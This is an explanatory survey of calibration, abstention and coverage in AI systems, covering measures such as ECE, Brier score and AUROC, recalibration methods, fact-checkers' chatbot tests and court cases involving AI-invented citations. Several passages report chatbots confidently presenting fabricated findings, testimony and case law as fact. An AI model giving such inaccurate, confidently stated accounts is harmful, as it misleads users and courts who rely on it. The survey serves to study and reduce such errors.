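# Calibrated confidence, abstention and the reporting of error against coverage in AI systems

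## Confident errors and the option not to answer

An AI system's mistakes do the most damage when nothing in the answer suggests it may be wrong. Calibration and abstention are two connected remedies. A calibrated system gives each answer a level of confidence that matches how often answers given that level of confidence are right. A system that can abstain withholds an answer when its confidence is too low. Researchers study both in language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and in other software, such as programs that screen medical images.

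In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize an academic paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The real paper is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change written in workshops by members of two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It did not examine memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and such a precise number makes a sentence seem checked. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper.

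### From a wrong answer to harm

In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT produced fake police testimony, a lawyer filed it without vetting it, and the state's high court fined the lawyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

This kind of harm occurs only when a system gives a wrong answer with no sign of doubt and the person who receives it relies on it without checking. In Illingworth's case, a check caught the error, but most people who ask for a summary of a paper did not write it, and many do not look at the source. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The second International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in February 2026, found that leading models still give "confident but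 incorrect answers at significant rates", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The review also found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either because they miss signs of an error or because they trust the system's judgement over their own.

Courts have mostly tried to repair the third step. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The rule is sensible, but the person checking has to give every citation the same attention because they can't tell which ones need checking.

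Calibration helps with the second step. If the 27% claim had come with a confidence of 30%, a reader would have had a reason to open the paper, and could have checked a claim at 99% less carefully. Software can also use the confidence, passing on answers above some threshold and sending the rest to a person. But the confidence only helps if someone or something reads it, and the people in the Safety Report who miss cues may miss this one too.

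Abstention works on the first step: the system gives no answer, so there is no wrong answer for anyone to believe. This is the more reliable option for users who do not check answers, but it also has the greater drawback, since some of the withheld answers would have been right.

### What fact-checkers found in 2026

In February 2026 the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims that its reporters were about to debunk. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to five models: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 (the chatbot on the social network X) and three versions of Google's Gemini. The team asked again after publishing its article. In the first five months it identified 39 major errors. For instance, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and Grok misidentified a 2022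 fire in Saudi Arabia as one in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks.

Full Fact's list of 39 entries includes 33 from before its articles appeared and six from after. A single entry can cover wrong answers from as many as four models, so the number of wrong answers is higher than 39. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The questions were hard by design because they concerned new falsehoods, often in breaking news, when the web held little to contradict them. Some models corrected their answers once a fact check was online, but others did not. Grok corrected one false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly added that he was not the mayor.

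Both companies that replied objected to the method. Google said that Full Fact had reached out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. This is a fair point about what ordinary users see, but it does not explain all the errors, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three versions, accounts for all or part of nine entries on the list. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and said that including the image or video files in the prompts would have been a better test than linking to social media posts. But a model that cannot open the image behind a link should decline to identify it, and ChatGPT instead identified a fake image of a political rally in Wigan as "the East Lancs car boot sale".

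Full Fact followed the trial with a more systematic benchmark. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 of them. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID. The annotators scored five criteria, including transparency, which covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and admits its limits. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Most of the failures were less obvious than a misplaced missile strike. Models presented old figures as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Readers have little chance of noticing these errors because the answers are nearly right and nothing indicates that a caveat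 is missing.

Chatbots did better in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The chance of a confident error therefore depends heavily on the product and the kind of question, and users usually have no error rate for either.

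### Invented citations in court

Court records are better evidence of harm than chatbot tests, because by the time a judge writes about an invented citation, somebody has already acted on it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

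Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. He includes cases where a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on material made up by an AI system. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions, included at his discretion, where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The database held 1,398 in early May 2026 and, Hicks reports, more than 2,000 by mid-November. It has grown by roughly four decisions a day since the start of the year.

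Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who often cannot afford a lawyer and are poorly equipped to check citations. But professionals miss these errors too, and fabricated authorities have ended up in decisions about other people's rights. Charlotin's entries for spring 2026 include a Georgia case in which both a prosecutor and a judge had used fabricated case law. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

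Specialist products do not remove the problem. Many legal research tools retrieve real documents before they generate an answer, but UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that still found made-up content at rates of 17% to 33%. Charlotin's entries for two days in late April 2026 include three US lawyers who received financial penalties after using tools from LexisNexis or the legal assistant CoCounsel.

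The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings drew on AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. AI use has also grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of bad filings could therefore rise even if models made fewer errors per answer. The totals also depend on how cases are collected and which ones are counted. According to Zeta's *Courts cracking down on error strewn AI assisted legal briefs*, a wire story from the news agency AFP, Charlotin's database is crowd-sourced and held 59 British cases out of 1,600 at the time. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports that a barrister's separate UK tracker reached 100 cases in October, but Lee counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

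### The basic terms

To decide how far to rely on a given system, a hospital or law firm needs a few exactly defined quantities, which Full Fact's 39 errors and Charlotin's 2,000 decisions don't provide. The examples in the table describe one imaginary system that receives 1,000 questions, answers 700 and gets 35 of those answers wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence score | A number attached to an answer, meant to express how likely the answer is to be correct | The system attaches 0.8, or 80%, to one of its answers |
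| Calibration | Agreement between confidence and results | Of 200 answers with 80% confidence, about 160 are right |
| Abstention | Withholding an answer because it is too likely to be wrong | The threshold is 75%, the best candidate answer has 60%, and the system withholds it |
| Coverage | The share of all cases that the system answers itself | 700 of 1,000, or 70% |
| Selective error rate | The share of wrong answers among the cases the system chose to answer | 35 of 700, or 5% |
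| Marginal error rate | Wrong answers given, as a share of all cases, including those withheld | 35 of 1,000, or 3.5% |
| Handoff | Passing a withheld case to a person or another procedure | Of the 300 withheld cases, 250 go to a specialist |

The two error rates are easy to mix up. A vendor can make a system look safer by quoting the marginal rate, which falls whenever the system withholds a wrong answer and does not rise when it withholds a right one. A user who has just received an answer needs the selective rate.

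Calibration also differs from accuracy. A system that attaches 30% confidence to every answer and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that identifying its own limits can be easier for a weak model than for a stronger one. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

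In an example from the same article, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation by one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. It confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The disagreement between the answers was a good sign of doubt, but someone who asked only once would not have seen it.

### Refusals and unanswerable questions

A chatbot that declines to give instructions for making a weapon because a policy forbids them is making a safety refusal, not abstaining in the sense used here. It may well be able to answer correctly. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) says that a system abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, whereas it makes a safety refusal when a policy requires one, whatever its confidence. Ravikumar would have safety benchmarks score refusals, separately from any test of capability, because mixing the two would make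 both results harder to interpret.

The practical reason to separate safety refusals from low-confidence abstentions is that they need different fixes. Suppose that 100 of the 300 withheld cases in the table were safety refusals. A better confidence score would not change those 100, and an operator who saw only "70% coverage" might spend months improving the wrong component.

Nobody can say what next week's lottery numbers will be, or answer a question too ambiguous to have a single answer. For such questions, "nobody can know this" is the correct response, and a system can give it with high confidence. The question about Kalai's birthday is different because it has an answer, which the chatbot lacked. Withholding an answer gives up a chance of being right only when the question is answerable, so a test with many unanswerable questions will make a cautious system look better than it is.

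All of this applies most easily to questions with one right answer, which a system can get right, get wrong or decline to answer. Longer answers are harder to classify because they can be partly right and partly wrong. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then described interventions by King Charles that had never happened. The ideal response would have stopped after the correct part. Ravikumar treats partial answers as a separate category and leaves open how to score them.

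### Why an error rate needs the coverage beside it

A system that withholds every answer is useless, but its marginal error rate is zero. Its selective error rate is undefined because there are no answers to divide by. Real systems fall between answering nothing and answering everything, so a low error rate may come from skill or merely from answering very little.

OpenAI published an unusually clear example in 2025, with results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The coverage and selective error rates below are calculated from its figures.

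| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Marginal error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Selective error rate | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, the measure most leaderboards use to rank models. It answered about 51 more questions in every hundred, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Scoring only right answers rewards guessing, which is one reason models guess. However, gpt-5-thinking-mini was also unreliable. It declined to answer more than half of the questions, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Its 26% error rate does not show this because it is calculated across all questions, including those the model did not answer.

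The system with the lower error rate is not always the better choice. Suppose one system answers 100 of 1,000 cases with one error, and another answers 900 with 27 errors, so their selective error rates are 1% and 3%. A clinic with enough specialists to examine the other 900 cases properly might prefer the first system. If the specialists have time for only 200, the first system leaves 700 patients without any answer. The second leaves none, because the specialists can examine all 100 cases it doesn't answer.

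## Measuring and correcting calibration

A clinic that withholds every answer below 80% confidence needs answers with 80% confidence to be right about 80% of the time. A single answer cannot show whether they are, because even a perfectly calibrated system should get about one in five of them wrong. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so measuring it requires a large set already marked right or wrong.

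### From groups of answers to one number

The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The table shows this comparison for an imaginary test of 1,000 answers, 640 of them right.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap (points) | Gap × share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
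| 0–20% | 50 | 10% | 10 (20%) | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20–40% | 100 | 30% | 35 (35%) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 40–60% | 150 | 50% | 75 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 120 (60%) | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80–100% | 500 | 95% | 400 (80%) | 15 | 7.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 72.5% | 640 (64%) | | 10.5 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In the example, the two lowest bins lie above the line and the two highest below it, so the system is slightly underconfident in its low-confidence answers and much too confident in its high-confidence ones. A plain diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, and in the example half of them are in the top one. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision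 and System One models in rheumatology*, add this information by drawing larger points for fuller bins.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *B* is the number of bins, *n* is the number of answers, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number in bin *b*, acc is the share of right answers in that bin, and conf is the average confidence in it. For the example, the formula gives 10.5 points, or 0.105. Subtracting overall accuracy from overall confidence would give only 8.5 points, because underconfidence in the low-confidence bins cancels some of the overconfidence in the high-confidence bins. Where poor calibration in a single bin could do great harm, the tester can instead report the largest gap between confidence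 and accuracy in any bin, which is 15 points here.

This measure became common in AI research after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to compare older and newer image classifiers. The average confidence of a five-layer network of a 1990s design closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

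### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score, which dates from weather forecasting in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the result *z*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 95% confidence scores 0.0025, and a wrong one scores 0.9025. A model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time averages 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses as its baseline.

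Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right, and its penalty is the squared difference between its reported confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. In general, a model with probability *p* of being right that reports *c* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, as here, reporting the true probability is the only best strategy. Many sensible-looking rules are not strictly proper. Penalizing the absolute difference, for example, would reward exaggeration, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

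The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It has no upper limit, so one wrong answer given with total certainty can make the average infinite. Developers also use proper rules as training rewards, but Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stress that propriety is a feature of the rule and does not guarantee anything about how the trained model behaves on new data.

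The Brier score mixes two qualities, and a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so zero is the best value, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is high when the confidence score sorts answers into groups with very different chances of being right. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, so no confidence score can change it. If every answer in a bin of the table has that bin's average confidence, the Brier score is 0.014 − 0.034 + 0.230 = 0.210. Perfect recalibration would lower this system's score by only 0.014.

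### Why calibration is not enough

A model that is right 83.6% of the time and attaches 83.6% confidence to every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy. But its confidence scores are no use for abstention, because they are the same for every answer. The model answers everything at a threshold of 80% and nothing at 90%, so no threshold gets the error rate on the questions it answers below 16.4%.

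Anyone can produce such a score by replacing every confidence value with the overall accuracy. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this "absurd", since it achieves a perfect ECE by discarding all the score's information about individual cases. The Brier score is harder to game this way, but it can also mislead. The constant score gets 0.137, much better than the 0.210 of the system in the table, whose score does contain some information. The whole advantage comes from the uncertainty term, which is lower here because the model with the constant score is right more often. Brier scores compare two confidence scores fairly only when both apply to the same answers.

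The usual measure of ranking ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the area more simply, as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets won, counting a tie as half a win. A constant score gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and perfect separation gets 1. The system in the table gets 0.71.

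A score can also rank perfectly and be badly calibrated. Suppose a model is right nine times out of ten but attaches 30% confidence to each right answer and 20% to each wrong one. Its confidence is far too low, but its AUROC is still 1, and an operator who set the threshold at 25% would release no errors. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives another example, from an experiment in which people judge whether a cell is a blast, an immature blood cell. Somebody who was completely certain and wrong every time would have the highest possible resolution, because reversing the judgements would make them all correct.

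Real scores show the same conflict in a milder form. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence score on the same 842 questions, using small open models from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Source of the score | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
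| The model's own statement | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| A classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Choosing by ECE would favor the model's own stated confidence, which has the worst Brier score and half the resolution of the agreement score. Stated confidence did well on ECE because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, it never went above 50% after calibration. These models are old and small, so the figures can't be used to predict how a current system would do, but ECE and the Brier score can conflict for the same arithmetical reason with any model.

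A model's ECE can reveal little about how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Madrid-García and colleagues gave 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish medical examinations to several models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. On the Spanish versions, two of these models, Jev and Clef, had similar accuracy and almost the same ECE (0.030 and 0.035), but Jev's AUROC was 0.904 and Clef's was 0.851. The difference in AUROC is uncertain because Jev made only 12 errors and Clef 14.

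### Repairing the numbers

Common methods for correcting calibration adjust a model's confidence scores without changing the model itself. They need a held-out set of answers already marked correct or incorrect. Guo and colleagues compared several of these methods and found that the simplest, temperature scaling, was often the most effective.

A classifier first gives each option *j* a raw number *z<sub>j</sub>*, known as a logit, and then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant *T* before that step:

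$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top option has a probability of 94% at *T* = 1 and 74% at *T* = 2. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the best logarithmic score on the held-out set. Accuracy does not change, because the option with the largest logit still has the highest probability.

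Temperature scaling needs the original logits or something close to them. Brom and Weigang could not use it on Jev, which returns probabilities rounded to the nearest hundredth. In roughly three out of four answers, this rounding gives one option 1.00 and the others zero, and no temperature can change those values.

Platt scaling fits two constants, *a* and *b*, and replaces a raw score *z* with σ(*az* + *b*), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never falls as the raw score increases, and assumes no particular shape beyond that. Histogram binning is cruder and gives every answer in a bin that bin's accuracy as its new confidence. For the system in the table, binning would replace 95% with 80% in the top bin and lower the Brier score to 0.196. The AUROC would remain 0.71, because the accuracies of the bins already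 rise with confidence.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a correction leaves AUROC and the whole risk-coverage curve unchanged if it is a strictly increasing function of the old score. Platt scaling meets this condition whenever its slope *a* is positive. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of two answers, but it can give the same score to answers that previously had different ones. Histogram binning can reverse the order if the answers in a lower bin are more accurate on average than those in a higher one.

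Temperature scaling can change AUROC when there are more than two options, because it can change how answers rank by confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* lists it among the repairs that leave AUROC unchanged, but this is only guaranteed with two options. Suppose one answer has 60% on its top option and 13% on each of three others, while another has 55% on its top option, 45% on one other and almost nothing on the rest. At *T* = 2, the first answer's top option drops to about 41% and the second's only to about 52%, so the second answer now ranks above the first.

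Temperature scaling seems to have little effect in practice on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-4.1 had an average confidence of 97% on 554 decisions and was right on 53% of them. A temperature of 16.5 cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.442 to 0.157. AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference that could easily be chance.

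Recalibration can bring a score's values closer to actual accuracy, but it adds almost nothing to the score's ability to distinguish errors from correct answers. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), isotonic regression halved a research assistant's ECE to 0.164, while the area under its risk-coverage curve barely changed. High temperatures can lower ECE simply by reducing confidence on all questions alike, which brings it closer to average accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes this effect with fitted temperatures of mostly 5 to 10. Training for calibration has a similar weakness. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), rewarding a model for calibration lowered its ECE but did not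 improve its AUROC.

Recalibrating by subgroup can correct errors that cancel out in the overall average. Suppose a chatbot gives 80% confidence to its answers on history and on law, but is right on 95% of the history questions and 65% of the law questions. With equal numbers of each, the chatbot is perfectly calibrated on average, yet someone with a legal question gets a misleading number. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) therefore proposes calibration among similar questions. Recalibrating each subject separately would move the history answers to 95% and the law answers to 65%. This would also improve the ranking of answers by confidence, because it uses information about the subject that the old score did not contain. However, each correction has fewer labelled answers to learn from, and the system must identify which group a new question belongs to.

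Any correction also depends on the cases used to fit it. Jev was well calibrated on the rheumatology examinations, but on 52 harder diagnostic cases it gave its answers an average probability of 66% and got half of them right. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, accuracy fell from 98.5% on the examinations to 84.6% on the diagnostic cases. Only 13 diagnostic answers had a probability that high, so the 84.6% is a rough estimate, but the overconfidence across all 52 cases is large.

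### Faults of expected calibration error

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins, so a published ECE means little without the number of bins and answers. With a single bin, the example in the table would have an ECE of 8.5 points instead of 10.5, because gaps in opposite directions would cancel. Very narrow bins can inflate ECE because each holds few answers. If a bin holds five answers with 70% confidence, the closest possible accuracies are 60% and 80%, so even a perfectly calibrated system will show a gap. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, going from 15 bins to 10 lowered the ECE of the internal-state classifier from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same answers.

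Some researchers draw the bins so that each holds the same number of answers, as in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). Others replace the bins with a smooth curve, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), which uses a version called SmoothECE. With either approach, a constant score can still get a perfect result, and neither approach tests whether the score is stable. According to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a well-calibrated method can still give different confidence values when the wording of a prompt changes slightly. The paper adds tests for this.

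Averaging can also hide a rare but serious error. One wrong answer given with 100% confidence among 10,000 answers adds at most 0.0001 to ECE. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that confidence values can always be arranged so that ECE falls below one divided by the number of answers. It proposes another measure, the calibrated size ratio, which is 1 under perfect calibration and higher when a system is overconfident.

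Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object to reporting calibration and ranking separately, because a user needs to know how good the resulting decisions to accept or reject answers are. They set one penalty for accepting a wrong answer and another for rejecting any answer, use the system's uncertainty to choose between accepting and rejecting, and average the resulting penalty over the range of possible rejection penalties. This gives a proper scoring rule that covers both calibration and ranking. An optional setting makes confident errors count more heavily, which they recommend where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. The method is a good way to choose between systems, but a developer cannot tell from a single figure whether a poor result calls for recalibration or for a better confidence score. The split into reliability and resolution is more useful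 for that.

The most thorough reply is to look for errors that an average hides. Dey and colleagues imagine a model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, although anyone who read the questions could predict every failure. If the model had reported 90%, recalibrating it to 80% would lower its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from information missing from the confidence score, and no conversion of that score can remove it.

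Dey and colleagues look for such errors by subtracting the confidence from the result of each answer and testing whether the differences are related to any feature of the questions. In the imaginary case, the differences average zero overall but −0.8 on the questions about time. The test compares only answers to different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to share mistakes, which could make a calibrated score look faulty. In simulations where the errors of two subgroups cancelled out, this audit found them, but a test of the score alone did not. The audit wrongly flagged calibrated scores about 5% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It can find only errors connected to the features the auditor chose, so a score that passes may still have other errors.

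Even a successful calibration correction can make a system less useful if nobody adjusts the threshold for accepting answers. In one test on mathematics problems, the operator accepted answers with at least 90% confidence. Refitting the correction lowered a Qwen model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

### Calibration when some answers are missing

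When a system abstains, it often produces no confidence score, so the calibration figure covers only the cases it answers. If the system in the table withholds every answer below 80% confidence, the ECE of the remaining 500 is 15 points, compared with 10.5 for all 1,000, although no score has changed. If the tester instead divides by all 1,000 cases and counts each withheld case as a gap of zero, the figure is 7.5. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) warns about this second calculation, under which a model can halve its apparent error by halving its coverage. It also describes a small model that seemed well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.089, after answering only 15 examples.

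Ravikumar compares models that left between 0.9% and 75.3% of questions unanswered, and concludes that their calibration figures are strictly comparable only at the same coverage. Ravikumar argues that a model that answers only when it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone. That is often true, but the system in the table would look worse calibrated, because its top confidence bin is its worst calibrated. Whether abstention makes calibration look better or worse depends on where a model's errors lie, so a reader cannot correct for it with a rule of thumb.

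One remedy is to obtain a confidence score even when the model withholds its answer. *I-CALM* (2026) does this and reports calibration for the answered cases and for all cases. *ConfidenceBench* treats a declined four-option question as a random guess with 25% confidence, since leaving it out would favour models that decline the hardest questions. Declined questions then receive an average Brier penalty of 0.1875, which is more than for a confident right answer and much less than for a confident wrong one.

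Calibration among the answered cases can also be a goal in itself. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, call this selective calibration. It requires that, of the accepted cases with a predicted risk of 70%, 70% turn out positive. Their example is a program that estimates from a CT scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor who knows the risk may plan the patient's care differently. An ordinary abstaining system answers the clear-cut cases and abstains on those with intermediate risk, where an accurate risk estimate would help most.

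Fisch and colleagues train a second model to withhold cases whose confidence score is unreliable, while keeping coverage above a minimum that the user sets. This model can keep a patient whose estimate of 30% is trustworthy and withhold one whose estimate of 95% is doubtful. On image classification and lung cancer tasks where the test data differed from the training data, the method reduced calibration error over the range of coverage levels by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules, such as withholding the least confident cases. For the cases it rejects, the program can still give its prediction and either withhold only the confidence score or mark the score as doubtful.

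## Where a language model's confidence score comes from

A program that classifies scans usually returns a probability with each result. A language model returns text, so its operator has to get a confidence score some other way. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) groups 16 methods by the access they need. Some use only the text, some need the probabilities the model computes while writing, and some need its internal state, which outside customers of a commercial model usually can't see. In tests on 17 datasets, how well a method worked depended on the task and the model. Deeper access raised the best results but did not guarantee an improvement.

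### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Each extra token lowers the product, so many developers take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. The arithmetic takes very little compute, but some commercial services do not provide the probabilities.

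The product of the token probabilities measures how likely the model was to write those exact words, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model that might write either "Paris" or "It's Paris" splits its probability between two forms of one answer. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the plain product on six small open models. The average calibration error (smoothed ECE) was 0.17 on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), 0.22 on writing commands for software tools and 0.15 on short summaries of scientific papers. The product was too high on the exam, where the answer is a single letter, and too low on the two tasks with longer answers.

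A model's uncertainty about its own tokens varies in how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), this measure had an average AUROC of only 0.59 on MMLU across pairs of small models. On trivia questions with a supporting text, it reached 0.86 for Llama-3-8B.

When a model reasons before answering, the relationship between the answer token's probability and correctness can reverse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, and fitted a formula that predicts from six signals whether an answer is right. A high probability on the answer token raised the predicted chance of a right answer when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. Althoubi's explanation is that the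 model has already settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the token's probability reflects only how firmly it settled. The reversal did not occur in the 32-billion-parameter version.

A variant, proposed by Kadavath and colleagues in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), is to show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. This measure, called P(True), requires one more short call to the model. Later tests have had mixed results. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.85 across four models and two question sets, counting only errors that changed when the model answered again. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reported an ECE of 0.39 for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level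 science test.

### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. This adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot. But the model generates this number as text, and without special training there is little reason to expect it to be accurate.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers. On the easiest level of one question set, where an answer could be off by 20 years and still count as correct, they were too cautious, stating 80.5% when their chance of being right was 92%. As the allowed error shrank, their confidence fell less than their accuracy and they became overconfident. Many of the stated values were multiples of five, as people's tend to be. Reasoning models used finer steps, and their confidence followed accuracy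 more closely.

Stronger models can badly misjudge their chances of solving hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7% but resolved only nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513 nearly equals the gap between those two percentages, so nearly all the calibration error was general overconfidence. Assigning every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have given a better Brier score (0.093) than the model's own estimates did (0.351). The model's AUROC was 0.714, so its scores were still somewhat useful for choosing which conjectures to try first, although nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely.

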